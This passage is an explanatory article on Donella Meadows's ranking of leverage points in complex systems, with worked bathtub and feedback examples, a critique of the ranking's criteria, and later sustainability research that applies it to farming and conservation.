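# Leverage Points: Where to Intervene in a Complex System

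## What a leverage point is: stocks, flows and feedback loops

A leverage point is a place in a complex system where a small change can produce a large change in the behaviour of the whole system. The term comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a company, a city, an economy or an ecosystem affect one another over time. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), a systems analyst and lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), popularised it with an essay ranking places to intervene, from numbers such as taxes at the weak end to a society's shared assumptions at the strong end. Sustainability scientists later built a research programme on the essay, and foundations and public bodies adopted its ideas.

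In the most-cited version, from 1999, Meadows describes leverage points as places where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". The definition doesn't specify what counts as small. A central bank can cut an interest rate by half a point in an afternoon, which is a small shift by any definition. Changing what people in a country think its economy is for is small only in the sense that it can be stated in one sentence. Understanding why Meadows would put both on the same list requires a few terms, nearly all of which she explains using a bathtub as an example.

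### Stocks and flows

Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, an introductory book that colleagues published after her death, treats the water in the tub as a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are flows, which fill the stock or empty it. If the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain takes away 8, the tub gains 2 litres a minute, and after ten minutes it holds 20 litres more than before. The rule is simple:

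stock next minute = stock now + inflow − outflow

The same rule applies to anything that accumulates, including intangible things. One of Meadows's examples is trust in public officials. Experience of a well-run government adds to that trust, and corruption reduces it.

People tend to focus on a stock's inflow and forget its outflow. Meadows notes that everyone understands that a new oil field prolongs the life of an oil-based economy, but fewer people see that burning less oil has the same effect on the stock. Stocks also change slowly. A tap can be opened in a second, but a tub gaining 2 litres a minute takes 50 minutes to gain 100 litres. The pollutants that destroy the ozone layer took decades to build up in the stratosphere and will take decades to leave it, whatever happens to emissions.

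### Feedback, gain and delay

A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own flows. Suppose a bather wants 100 litres in a tub that holds 60. With the drain shut, the bather sets the tap so that each minute's inflow closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The gap shrinks from 40 litres to 30, then 22.5, then about 17, more slowly each minute. This is a balancing loop, which pushes a stock towards a goal. The 1999 essay uses the older name, negative feedback loop, where "negative" means only that the loop opposes change. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature follows the same curve without anyone controlling it.

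If the bather closed half the gap each minute, the tub would fill sooner, but still to 100 litres. That fraction is a parameter, a number that sets how fast or how far a flow responds. Raising the goal to 150 litres would raise the final level. A balancing loop can also be too weak to reach its goal. If the drain stays open at 5 litres a minute, the water stops rising at 80 litres, because the bather then adds a quarter of the remaining 20-litre gap each minute, which just replaces the 5 litres that drain out. Meadows describes the same shortfall in a heated house, where the thermostat is set to 18°C but heat leaks through the walls and the room settles slightly below that temperature.

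In a reinforcing loop, by contrast, more of something produces still more of it, as with savings or an epidemic. The older name is positive feedback loop. A bathtub has no such loop, so Meadows turns it into a bank account with an extra tap that adds interest. At 7% a year, $100 becomes $107, the next year's interest is calculated on $107, and the balance doubles in about ten years. (Her shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate.) The gain of a loop is how strongly it amplifies a change each time round, and here it depends on the interest rate. At half the rate, 3.5%, doubling takes twenty years. After forty years the first account holds about fifteen times its opening balance and the second about four times.

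Real systems contain many loops at once, and their behaviour depends on which loops are strongest at the time. In Meadows's model of an economy's machines and factories, this capital yields output worth a third of its own value each year. A fifth of the output goes into new machines, so the reinforcing loop adds one fifteenth to the stock. If machines last fifteen years, wear removes one fifteenth each year and the stock stays level. If they last twenty years the stock grows exponentially, and if they last ten it shrinks. A modest change in the machines' lifetime has leverage here because the model starts near the point where the two loops balance. If machines lasted fifty years, reducing their lifetime to forty-five would not stop the growth.

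A feedback loop can also have a delay, the time between a change in a stock and the response to it. The bather who corrects a quarter of the gap each minute might have only a gauge that shows the level of three minutes ago. The bather adds 10 litres a minute and reaches 100 litres after four minutes, but the gauge reads 70, so the bather keeps adding water until it peaks at 115 litres. The bather then drains it, still using old readings, and it sinks to just under 95 before rising again. Reacting harder makes this worse. A bather who corrects half the gap each minute with the same gauge overshoots to 150 litres, then drops to 40, and the swings keep widening.

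*Thinking in Systems* gives the example of a car dealer who likes to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. Sales rise by 10% and stay there. She averages sales over five days, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. Her inventory falls too low, then climbs too high, then falls again. She decides to react faster and spreads her corrections over two days instead of three, which makes the swings much larger. When she spreads them over six days, the swings mostly die away. Meadows has the dealer describe her mistake as "High leverage, wrong direction". Her reaction time is a leverage point, and she found it without help, but her first instinct was to shorten it when lengthening it would have reduced the swings.

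### Forrester and the lever that managers push the wrong way

The dealer's complaint echoes Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the school of systems analysis in which Meadows trained. A profile in strategy+business traces his understanding of complex systems partly to his years designing servomechanisms (automatic control devices) for the US Navy. From 1956, he and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied the same ideas about feedback to companies, then cities, then the world. They first called the method industrial dynamics and later renamed it system dynamics.

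Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, described how his group studied companies in trouble. The group asked people at the key decision points what they were doing and why, then ran a computer model of those policies. In many cases, the policies alone were enough to produce the falling sales or unstable employment, regardless of market conditions. As the trouble grew, managers redoubled the efforts that were causing it.

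Meadows reports that Forrester liked to say people know intuitively where the leverage points are. He said he would often analyse a company and identify a leverage point, such as inventory policy or the size of the sales force, then discover that everyone there was already pushing hard on it in the wrong direction.

The anecdote does not quite fit what Forrester wrote in 1971. He claimed that every social system seems to have a few sensitive "influence points", that these are not where most people expect, and that someone who located one in a model would still probably move it the wrong way. The managers in the anecdote, by contrast, find the lever unaided. Meadows keeps both claims, writing that leverage points are not intuitive, or if they are, people use them backwards. In a later wording of the essay, printed in the journal Solutions, they only "frequently are not intuitive", which is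 easier to defend. Forrester based the claim in his 1971 article on his group's experience with companies and on runs of its own models, not on a count of how often people guessed right.

Meadows's classic example of a leverage point pushed in the wrong direction was economic growth. Forrester had said something similar about low-income housing in a 1969 model of cities. The Club of Rome, a private group of about fifty people from many countries, wanted to know how problems such as poverty, pollution and the depletion of resources are related. Forrester built a model with five main quantities: population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital devoted to agriculture. Meadows reports that he "came out with a clear leverage point", the growth of population and of the economy. She thinks world leaders are right to focus on growth but try to speed it up when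 they should slow it down. Growth comes from reinforcing loops, and the balancing loops that might keep it within limits work with long delays. Lowering the gain of the reinforcing loops gives the balancing loops time to act.

In one of Forrester's model runs, he raised capital investment by 20% from 1970, as a government might do to stop the quality of life from falling, and a pollution crisis arrived before resources ran short. In another, he instead cut the use of natural resources by 75%, and industry and population kept growing until pollution reduced the population to a sixth of its peak within twenty years.

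Still, the lever was less clear in the model than in Meadows's retelling. Forrester wrote only that it was "beginning to appear" that the rate of capital investment was a sensitive control point. The run in which the model world settled down needed five large cuts at once, rather than a small shift in one thing: capital investment by 40%, the birth rate by half, pollution by half, the use of natural resources by 75% and food production by 20%. Forrester built the model from assumptions about what affects what, rather than estimating it statistically from historical data, and he granted that such a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. He had found a leverage point in his model, but that doesn't establish that the world has one in the same place.

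### How Meadows came to write the list

Meadows first wrote the list at a meeting in the 1990s about the new global trade regime, made up of the North American Free Trade Agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and the World Trade Organization. By her own account, she grew angry as she listened. She thought people were inventing a huge new system with no idea how it would behave, and that it aimed at growth at any price. The people in the room meant well, but she thought the controls they proposed, small adjustments to numbers and weak balancing loops, were puny. She went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene in a system, in order of effectiveness. One person called the list brilliant, and another was puzzled.

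*Whole Earth* printed the first version in winter 1997. Two years later, Meadows expanded the list to twelve places to intervene in a paper for the Sustainability Institute, and an edited version became chapter six of *Thinking in Systems*. She drafted the book in 1993 but had not finished it when she died in 2001.

The two versions differ on the list Meadows first wrote on the flip chart. The magazine text, available as Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), ranks material stocks and flows second-weakest and a system's power of self-organisation third-strongest. In the 1999 essay's version of the list, material flows are fourth-weakest and the distribution of power over the rules is third-strongest. Both put numbers last and mindsets first. The discrepancy is small, and memory may explain it, but it suggests that Meadows was surer of the two ends of the ranking than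 of the middle.

Meadows wrote that her first list was "not exactly tightly reasoned", and she added items and changed the order after other analysts and activists questioned it. She thought the list distilled decades of rigorous modelling by many people, but she called even the longer version a work in progress and "not a recipe for finding leverage points". She offered it as an invitation to think more broadly about how systems change.

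Many readers of "Leverage Points" still want a recipe, and people disagree about whether it can provide one. If its ranking is roughly right, a ministry or foundation that spends its effort on standards and subsidies should move some of that effort towards rules, goals and shared assumptions, and should expect larger effects. Sceptics suspect that the list mostly helps people sound profound, because anyone can call for a new paradigm without committing anyone to do anything in particular. A fair test would be whether people who use the list choose different interventions from people who do not, and whether those interventions work better.

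## Meadows's twelve places to intervene and the reasons for their order

Meadows numbered the twelve places from 12, the weakest, to 1, the strongest. The last column of the table shows where each item ranked among the nine she wrote on the flip chart.

| Rank in 1999 | Place to intervene | Rank on the flip chart |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Parameters, such as subsidies, taxes and standards | 9 |
| 11 | Sizes of buffers, relative to their flows | absent |
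| 10 | Structure of material stocks and flows | 6 |
| 9 | Lengths of delays, relative to the rate of change | absent |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | 8 |
| 7 | Gain of reinforcing loops | 7 |
| 6 | Structure of information flows | 5 |
| 5 | Rules, such as incentives and punishments | 4 |
| 4 | Power to add, change or self-organise structure | absent |
| 3 | Goals of the system | 2 |
| 2 | Paradigm from which the system arises | 1 |
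| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | absent |

### Numbers, buffers, pipes and delays

Meadows's main example for parameters (12) is the US national debt, which she treats as a bathtub in reverse, a hole that taxes fill and spending deepens. Politicians spend most of their time arguing over the rates of each. She wrote that the hole kept getting deeper whichever party held power, only at different speeds. (The example was already out of date in 1999, because the federal budget ran a surplus from 1998 to 2001.) She also counts replacing staff or politicians as a parameter change, because new people who turn the same taps with the same information, goals and rules will produce much the same flows.

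Meadows argues that parameters rarely change a system's behaviour, by which she means its pattern over time. A stagnant economy usually stays stagnant after a change in tax rates, and a volatile one keeps swinging. The Federal Reserve's adjustments to interest rates have not ended business cycles, and decades of strict standards left the air in Los Angeles less dirty but not clean. By this measure, a policy can help many people and still have little leverage. Meadows accepts that parameters matter, especially in the short term and to whoever is "standing directly in the flow".

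Buffers (11) are stocks that are large relative to their flows, and they steady a system by absorbing shocks. Suppose a tub contains 100 litres of water, a basin contains 10, and in each the inflow matches the outflow. If both inflows rise by 2 litres a minute for five minutes, the extra 10 litres increase the water in the tub by a tenth but double the water in the basin. Lakes flood less often than rivers for the same reason, and soils rich in calcium withstand acid rain better than soils with little of it. But a large buffer is expensive to keep and makes a system slow to respond, which is why many firms switched to just-in-time inventories and accepted an occasional shortage.

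The structure of material stocks and flows (10) is the physical layout of a system. Planners laid out Hungary's roads so that traffic crossing the country had to pass through central Budapest. This determined much of the city's pollution and congestion, which traffic lights or speed limits could do little to reduce. A population's age structure is another example. The American baby boom strained primary schools, then high schools, colleges, and the markets for jobs and housing, and no government could change that order. Meadows also cites the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who saved energy by straightening bent pipes and widening narrow ones. In 1999 she claimed that similar work on every building in the United States would allow the country to close at least half its power plants. *Leverage Points*, the chapter of *Thinking in Systems* based on the essay, changes "at least half" to "many".

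Delays (9) can make a system swing between extremes. When Meadows used a shower in an old London hotel, the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so she got hot water, then cold, then hot again. A bath would have evened out the swings, but a shower has no buffer. The effect of a delay depends on how long it is compared with how fast the system changes. A power plant takes several years to build and may then run for thirty, but demand for electricity can change quickly, so almost every electricity industry swings between too much capacity and too little.

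People can deal with a harmful delay by shortening it or by slowing down whatever is changing. Meadows usually prefers to slow the change and warns that shortening a delay can backfire. She expected faster transfers of money and information to make financial markets swing more wildly.

### Feedback loops and information

With balancing loops (8), the list moves from the physical parts of a system to the parts that control it. A balancing loop needs a goal, a way to detect departures from it, and a response. An intervention can improve the monitoring or make the response faster or larger. The strength a loop needs depends on what it has to correct. Traditional limits on fishing worked until sonar and drift nets allowed a few boats to catch the last fish. Meadows also warns against removing loops that seldom operate, such as the emergency cooling system of a nuclear reactor. Removing one has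 no immediate effect, but it narrows the range of conditions the system can survive.

Meadows treats markets and elections as balancing loops. Prices correct imbalances between supply and demand, and voters correct governments. Both depend on accurate information, so she wants to protect it with measures such as truth-in-advertising laws and whistleblower protections.

Intervening in reinforcing loops (7) means lowering their gain. Meadows's social example is the "success to the successful" loop, in which winning a competition brings the resources to win the next one. Rich people collect interest, hire accountants to reduce their taxes and buy their children a good education. Anti-poverty programmes are balancing loops that counter this, but she thinks they are too weak. Progressive income taxes, inheritance taxes and good public schools weaken the reinforcing loop. But if the rich can persuade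 a government to drop those measures, the government becomes part of the loop.

Meadows ranks slowing reinforcing loops above strengthening balancing loops because unchecked growth can end badly. An epidemic, for example, may stop only when there is no one left to infect. If people reduce contact early, it ends with fewer infections. She compares slowing growth to slowing a car that is going too fast instead of asking for better brakes.

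Changing the structure of information flows (6) can create a feedback loop where none existed. Meadows's best-known examples are household electricity meters moved to where residents could see them and a public register of factories' toxic emissions. Her account of overfishing explains the mechanism better, because it describes a missing loop: nothing connects the number of fish left to the decision to buy another boat. The price of fish doesn't provide that feedback, because scarcity raises the price and makes the remaining fish more profitable to catch.

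The form of the information also matters. If all the users of an aquifer learn that the water table is falling, they may rush to pump what is left. Meadows would instead charge a price that rises steeply once people pump water faster than the aquifer refills. She also imagines making every town draw its water just downstream of its own waste pipe. She writes that such measures tend to be popular with the public and unpopular with people in power because people try to avoid accountability for their own decisions.

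### Rules, self-organisation and goals

Rules (5) set out what people in a system may do and what happens to them if they do something else. Meadows's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who opened up information in the Soviet Union and changed its economic rules. The example shows how large the effect of such changes can be, but because Gorbachev changed information flows and rules together, it is weak evidence of what rules do alone. Meadows isolated rules better in an exercise that asked her students to imagine a college with the same people and buildings but a different rule, such as tenure for professors who solve real-world problems instead of those who publish papers. Under that rule, professors would spend their time differently.

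Self-organisation (4) is a system's power to build new structure for itself, including new loops and new rules. It needs a varied stock of raw material and a way to test new combinations. In biological evolution, DNA is the raw material, mutation is one source of variety, and the environment does the testing. In technology, people draw on accumulated scientific knowledge, and markets, governments or foundations select what survives. Using this leverage point therefore means protecting variety and allowing experiments. Meadows calls the extinction of species a "systems crime" because it destroys material that evolution might have used. She says the idea is unpopular because encouraging experiments means giving up some control over the results.

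Goals (3) rank higher because everything below them on the list adapts to serve them. Meadows means the purpose of a whole system, rather than of a single part such as a thermostat, and the people inside the system may not recognise that purpose. Most people in a corporation would say its goal is profit. Meadows sees profit as only a condition of staying in business, and thinks the real goal is to grow and to bring customers, suppliers and regulators under the company's control.

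Replacing the person at the top of a system can matter a great deal, because a new leader may be able to change the system's goal. Meadows's example is Ronald Reagan, who kept repeating that the goal was to get government off people's backs. Not long before, she writes, a president could tell Americans to ask what they could do for the government. John F. Kennedy actually said "your country", so her version exaggerates the contrast with Reagan. She takes the change in public debate after Reagan as proof of how much a restated goal can do. But she also thinks growing corporate power let him get away with it, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the new goal and how much from shifts already under way.

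### Paradigms, and the power to transcend them

A paradigm (2) is the set of shared assumptions that makes some goals and rules seem reasonable and others absurd. Meadows lists a few from her own culture, including that growth is good and that a person can own land. She illustrates the idea with another of Forrester's sayings, that it doesn't matter how a country writes its tax law. People share an idea of a fair distribution of taxes, and exemptions, deductions and cheating move actual payments towards it whatever the law says. If he was right, a reform of tax rates will not last unless the idea of fairness also changes. Meadows offers no tax data to support the saying.

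Her advice on changing a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the term famous. She recommends continually pointing out the old paradigm's failures, speaking confidently from the new one, and putting people who hold the new one in visible and powerful positions. She advises working with the open-minded majority and not wasting time on reactionaries. She also suggests building a model of the system, which she says changed her own paradigms by forcing her to see the system from outside.

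The power to transcend paradigms (1) is at the top of the list. It means treating no worldview as true, including one's own, which leaves a person free to choose whichever paradigm suits their purpose. Meadows connects this to Buddhist enlightenment and writes that people who reach it "throw off addictions, live in constant joy, bring down empires", and sometimes die at the stake. She gives no worked example and barely explains how it works. It is also hard to know what would count as evidence for its rank, because this item describes the mind of the person intervening, while the others describe parts of the system.

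### What changed between nine places and twelve

Two of the changes since the flip chart affect how people can use the list. The first moved material flows from above both kinds of feedback loop to below them. In the 1999 text, Meadows calls physical structure crucial but "rarely a leverage point, because changing it is rarely quick or simple". She probably made the change soon after the meeting, since the magazine text that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted already includes it.

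The other change is that self-organisation replaced "the distribution of power over the rules of the system", which has no entry of its own among the twelve. Meadows still discusses power in the entry on rules, where she observes that the US Supreme Court has more power than Congress because it interprets the rules for writing rules. She also reworded the entry on paradigms. On the flip chart, a system's "power structure" arises from its paradigm, but the 1999 version says only "structure".

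She doesn't explain why. The omission is odd because power over rules was central to her anger at the meeting. She objected that corporations had designed the new trade rules for their own benefit and that most of the meetings were closed, even to the press. The full essay covers all of this under number 5, but someone who knows only the twelve headings could work through them all without asking who gets to write the rules.

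### Two criteria in one ranking

Meadows's reason for ranking physical structure low raises a problem for the whole order. She presents the list as a ranking by effectiveness, but she ranks several items by how easy they are to change. The table below sets out what she says about each.

| Place | Its effect, according to Meadows | How easy it is to change, according to Meadows |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers (11) | "sometimes magical" | Usually physical and hard to alter |
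| Physical structure (10) | Can be enormous | Often the slowest and most expensive change |
| Delays (9) | Large enough to rank high | Often impossible to alter |
| Information flows (6) | Can be powerful | Usually easier and cheaper than rebuilding |
| Paradigms (2) | Transforms the whole system | Societies resist this more than anything else |

The entry on delays shows most clearly that Meadows's order depends on both effect and ease of change. She writes that she "would list delay length as a high leverage point" if delays were easier to change. Ranking by effect alone would move buffers, physical structure and delays up, while ranking by ease alone would put paradigms at the bottom. Yet she ranks paradigms high even though they are harder to change than delays.

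Meadows anticipates the objection that paradigms should come last because nothing else about a system is harder to change. She answers that "there's nothing physical or expensive or even slow in the process of paradigm change", and that in a single person it can happen in a millisecond. She adds that whole societies are different.

That addition undoes most of the answer. She has just defined a paradigm as an idea shared across a society, so one person's change of mind does not change it. She also contradicts the claim about speed in her discussion of delays, where she argues that technology and markets cannot adjust fast enough to keep up with rapid growth, partly because "prices and ideas don't change instantly either, not through a whole global culture".

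Her examples can support a better defence. The obstacles she counts against buffers, structure and delays are mostly physical. No campaign can make a forest grow faster or a child mature sooner, and enlarging a dam means pouring concrete. The obstacle to a new paradigm is other people's resistance, which has no fixed duration and sometimes collapses. On this reading, Meadows ranks places by their effect and lowers a place's rank only when physical facts make it hard to change. This principle is consistent and fits the table fairly well.

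Two difficulties remain. First, not every buffer or delay is physical. The car dealer in *Thinking in Systems* could decide to change her reaction time, and a shop can decide to hold more stock. Meadows allows for this when she says that changing a delay can have big effects if it can be changed at all, so a delay that can be changed may matter more than its low rank suggests. Second, a new paradigm has to work through the same slow physical stocks. If everyone in a country decided tomorrow that cars should use far less fuel, the old cars would still be on the road. By Meadows's figure, an inefficient fleet takes ten to twenty years to turn over.

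Later writers have resolved the ambiguity differently, often without saying so. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative … And What Else?*, describes leverage points as places where the least effort yields the greatest reward, which makes leverage a ratio of effect to effort. *Systems approaches in public health* (2025) arranges them from low to high effectiveness and leaves effort out. *Long drives and red tape* (2022), a study of how rural US veterans reach primary care, ranks the points by both how much change they can produce and how difficult they are. At one end is a change to how far a veteran must live from a clinic to qualify for care elsewhere, and at the other is a switch to a single-payer health system.

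*Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* (2023), a review of research on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, combines the two criteria into a single scale. The scale runs from shallow places, which are relatively easy to change and have little effect on the system, to deep places, which are harder to change and could transform it. This doesn't match Meadows's text, in which road networks and dams are near the bottom of the list but very hard to change.

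It also changes how the ranking can be used. If intervening in one place has ten times the effect of intervening in another but takes ten times the effort, the return on effort is the same, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, a ministry would need estimates of both effect and difficulty. Suppose it has a 90% chance of tightening a standard and, for the same money and staff time, a 2% chance of changing the goal of the whole system. The new goal would have to do more than 45 times as much good to be the better bet. It might well do so, since a standard that leaves a system's behaviour unchanged may do very little good. But Meadows provides no such estimates, so a ministry cannot make this choice from the order of her list alone.

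### The caveats Meadows attached

Meadows calls the list tentative and its order "slithery", and says every item has exceptions that can move it up or down. She kept both remarks from the first draft in *Leverage Points*.

She also warns that "the higher the leverage point, the more the system will resist changing it". If this is true, attempts at the top of the list are the most likely to fail, and a high rank alone is a poor reason to start there. Her own examples suggest that resistance rises less steadily than that. People "fight fierce battles" over taxes and the minimum wage, which she puts at the bottom, but moving an electricity meter to the front hall, an example from the middle of the list, is unlikely to start a fight.

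Meadows's largest caveat is that parameters become leverage points when they enter "ranges that kick off one of the items higher on this list". For example, birth rates and interest rates set the gain of reinforcing loops, and some goals, such as a thermostat setting, are themselves numbers. The 1999 essay adds that a system can sit at the edge of chaos, where a tiny change in a number tips it into disorder. In Forrester's world model, raising the growth rate of capital eventually turns steady growth into oscillation and then chaos, but only at rates equivalent to doubling the economy within a year. The book chapter omits the passages on chaos.

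This caveat applies to more than a few unusual cases, because parameters help set the strength of every feedback loop. Meadows names taxes in the heading of number 12 as a typical weak intervention. But she also lists pollution taxes under number 8 as a way to strengthen a balancing loop, and progressive income and inheritance taxes under number 7 as a way to weaken a reinforcing one. A tax's rank therefore depends on how it affects the loops around it, so a minister deciding whether to raise one has to analyze the particular system to find its rank.

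If every number that turns out to matter is reclassified as a higher item on the list, the claim that parameters have little leverage can never be wrong. Meadows avoids this problem by adding a claim that could be false, that critical numbers are rarer than people think because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay well away from critical ranges. She illustrates this with a landlord who struggled to calculate a fair rent from his tenants' incomes, his mortgage and his own labour. A financial adviser told him that no exact figure existed, only a wide range in which both sides got a reasonable deal. Within that range, the precise rent hardly mattered. One case is not evidence of how most systems behave, however, and Meadows gives no count of how many systems sit near a critical range.

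## The case for aiming at a system's rules and goals

A group of sustainability scientists at Leuphana University in Germany turned Meadows's list into a research programme. In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017) argue that humanity remains on a largely unsustainable path partly because their own field has failed to address root causes. They think many interventions target places that are easy to see and adjust but have little power to transform a system. They want researchers to pay more attention to the rules and goals that make a system behave as it does.

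### Why depth should matter

Abson and colleagues group Meadows's twelve leverage points into four system characteristics, with three points in each. They call parameters and feedbacks shallow, and design and intent deep. The farming examples in the table come from *Using a leverage points perspective to compare social-ecological systems* (Fischer, Abson and colleagues, 2022).

| Characteristic | Meadows's places | Example from farming |
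|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers (12), buffers (11), physical structure (10) | How much fertiliser farmers use |
| Feedbacks | Delays (9), balancing loops (8), reinforcing loops (7) | How far a lake can absorb farm nutrients and stay clear |
| Design | Information flows (6), rules (5), self-organisation (4) | Whether farmers can organise themselves to share a pasture sustainably |
| Intent | Goals (3), paradigms (2), transcending paradigms (1) | Whether a country aims to maximise food exports or to control its own food supply |

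The argument for targeting a system's rules and goals extends Meadows's point that everything below the goal adapts to serve it. People's values and assumptions determine a system's intent, which shapes its design. The design determines which feedback loops operate and how strongly. Together, intent, design and feedbacks limit which parameters people can change and how much difference those changes make.

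Fischer and colleagues apply this to the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy, which subsidises farmers. The EU has added environmental measures to the policy, but critics say they are too weak to stop biodiversity loss. Fischer and colleagues think the measures fail because the policy's institutions favour large-scale industrial farming, and those institutions are based on the belief that agriculture exists to produce more food. In their view, the system is "delivering rather well what it was intended and designed to do".

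If Abson and colleagues are right that a system's deep characteristics constrain its shallow ones, shallow changes will often fall short on their own. That doesn't mean deep changes are enough, or that anyone knows how to make them. Abson and colleagues say the strength of this constraint still needs research. They also accept that influence can run the other way, as when a better understanding of climate change alters what people want. A reviewer at Södertörn University in Sweden found the scheme useful for teaching but described the paper's themes as "more claims for further research than verified facts". Five years later, Fischer and colleagues still presented the greater influence of deep characteristics as a hypothesis.

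### Protected land at four depths

Ives, Abson and colleagues (2018), in *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability*, illustrate the scheme with land set aside for wildlife. The share of its land that a country protects is a parameter, and a government might raise it from 15% to 20%. Ives and colleagues call such increases crucial but expect them to achieve little without deeper changes.

They give no example of a feedback, but suppose an agency counts a threatened bird every five years and protects more nesting habitat whenever numbers fall. Counting every year would shorten the delay in this balancing loop, and protecting twice as much habitat for each lost pair would strengthen the loop. The amount of protected land would then depend on how the birds were doing as well as on a fixed target.

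At the level of design, Ives and colleagues suggest giving biodiversity a right to persist. If that right were law, a campaigner might be able to stop a road in court even if it crossed no nature reserve. At the level of intent, the goal would change from exploiting nature to respecting it. Officials who see land mainly as a resource ask how much of it the economy can spare for wildlife. If their goal were to respect nature, they might instead ask a developer to justify using the land at all.

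A system's rules can limit what a parameter such as a budget achieves. Suppose an agency has €9 million a year to pay farmers to leave land to wildlife. Each hectare earns a farmer €200 from crops and €250 from a subsidy for cultivated land, so the agency has to offer €450 and can afford 20,000 hectares. If parliament abolished the subsidy, €200 would be enough, and the same budget would cover 45,000 hectares. Under the old rules, the agency's officials could work much harder and still not come close to that.

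But a subsidy is itself one of Meadows's parameters, so whether this constraint counts as shallow or deep depends on how someone describes it.

### Three farming regions

Fischer and colleagues applied the four characteristics to regions they already knew well: sheep and wheat country in south-eastern Australia, villages in central Romania, and smallholdings and coffee forests in south-western Ethiopia. They condensed the findings of more than 60 publications into one-sentence statements, assigned each to a depth, and judged whether it described a problem for sustainability. Their published tables contain 69 statements.

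| Depth | Statements | Problems for sustainability | True of all three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 | 10 | 14 |
| Feedbacks | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Design | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| Intent | 15 | 11 | 13 |

Statements about design and intent describe problems more often than statements about parameters do. The three regions are also most alike at the level of intent. In each, the dominant goal was to intensify conventional farming, and people with other visions were a minority.

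This diagnosis is useful, but it is weaker evidence than it seems from the numbers. The same researchers chose, sorted and rated the statements, and they admit that this was somewhat subjective. A statement about intent, such as that people put short-term benefits first, is also more general than one about the size of farms, so it will fit more places. Some of the sorting is debatable too. For example, the statement that good information flows help people adapt is listed under feedbacks, although information flows belong under design in the group's own scheme.

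Finding a problem in a region's goals does not mean that anyone can change them directly. Fischer and colleagues say it is not possible, and not necessarily appropriate, to engineer new values into a society. They suggest that reformers may need to take an "intervention detour" through rules or parameters.

### Causes and purposes

Fischer and Riechers (2019), in *A Leverage Points Perspective on Sustainability*, claim that this perspective has four advantages. One is that it combines causal explanations, which describe how variables affect one another, with teleological ones, which describe what people are trying to achieve.

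The Australian farms show why both are useful. Native trees there regenerate poorly because livestock graze heavily and the trees are ill adapted to fertiliser. A causal loop diagram, which maps factors joined by arrows marked plus or minus, could show this causal explanation. But it would not show why farmers graze and fertilise as they do. Fischer and colleagues found that "holistic" graziers, who pay close attention to the farm as a whole, move their animals between paddocks and use few inputs. Trees generally regenerated better on their land than on conventional farms. Planting schemes would make no significant difference to tree cover under conventional grazing.

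This is some of the group's most concrete support for looking at intent. But it compares farmers who chose different methods, and they may differ in other ways. Changing a farmer's mind also might not be enough, since farmers switching to holistic grazing faced financial, technical and social barriers. Government funding made these barriers worse, partly because drought aid did not depend on how farmers treated the land.

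Teleological explanations can also be circular. If researchers conclude that a farm policy aims at production because it increases production, they can't use that aim to explain the increase. They need separate evidence of intent, such as what officials wrote when they designed the policy or which objective officials protect when two conflict.

Fischer and Riechers also see an advantage in the perspective's explicit recognition of deep places, where intervention is difficult but likely to be transformative. This helps only if deep changes do have larger effects, which is the point in dispute. They also value the perspective for drawing attention to how shallow and deep changes affect each other. A shallow change sometimes prepares the way for a deeper one, and sometimes works only after a deeper one has happened.

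Leverage points can also serve as a boundary object, something that people from different disciplines can work on together even if they understand it differently. An ecologist and a lawyer can both place their findings in the same four categories. But sharing these terms can hide disagreement about what they mean. When the group assembled a special issue on leverage points in 2021, its editors noticed that what one author called a leverage point, another called a system or an intervention. They took this variety as a sign of the idea's value.

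### The three realms of leverage

Abson and colleagues also propose three "realms of leverage", subject areas in which they expect to find deep leverage: reconnecting people to nature, restructuring institutions, and rethinking how people produce and use knowledge. Readers often confuse these with the four characteristics, which describe where in a system an intervention acts. Even Fischer and colleagues, a team that includes Abson, call the characteristics "realms of leverage".

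Institutions tend to reinforce themselves and resist change, so Abson and colleagues suggest using crises as openings for reform, or deliberately destabilising an institution once reformers understand it well. They also suggest studying institutional failures elsewhere and managing an institution's decline so that its knowledge and networks survive. On knowledge, they want scientists to work on solutions as well as problems, learn together with people outside universities, and make values an explicit part of research.

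Ives and colleagues developed the agenda for reconnecting people to nature. They distinguish five kinds of connection: material (using what nature provides), experiential (spending time in it), cognitive (knowledge and attitudes), emotional, and philosophical (beliefs about how people should treat nature). Interventions to strengthen these connections exist at every depth. Building with local timber changes a material flow, and a label showing how far food has travelled gives shoppers feedback. A new school curriculum changes the rules, and forest kindergartens may change what children come to value.

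Ives and colleagues hypothesize that a transformation requires inner connections to nature, such as beliefs and knowledge, and that outer ones, such as local food, can only support it. The evidence is thin, and they acknowledge that research has paid "scant empirical attention" to reconnection as a way to change whole societies. Some studies found that people with more experience of nature are more willing to donate to conservation, and that farmers who feel connected to nature protect more vegetation. These correlations don't show which came first, and other studies found that people who already care about nature visit parks more often.

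*Key advantages of the leverage points perspective to shape human-nature relations* (Riechers, Loos and colleagues, 2021) describes three paradigm shifts that could strengthen people's connections with nature. People would give more weight to their relationships with nature, see themselves as stewards of land, and judge an economy by human well-being instead of growth. One study it discusses suggests that conservation policies often fail because they consider nature's usefulness or its worth in itself but ignore what a place means to the people who live there. That may be true, but policies can also fail for lack of money or enforcement, and a study would have to separate these causes.

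### The project and its nine questions

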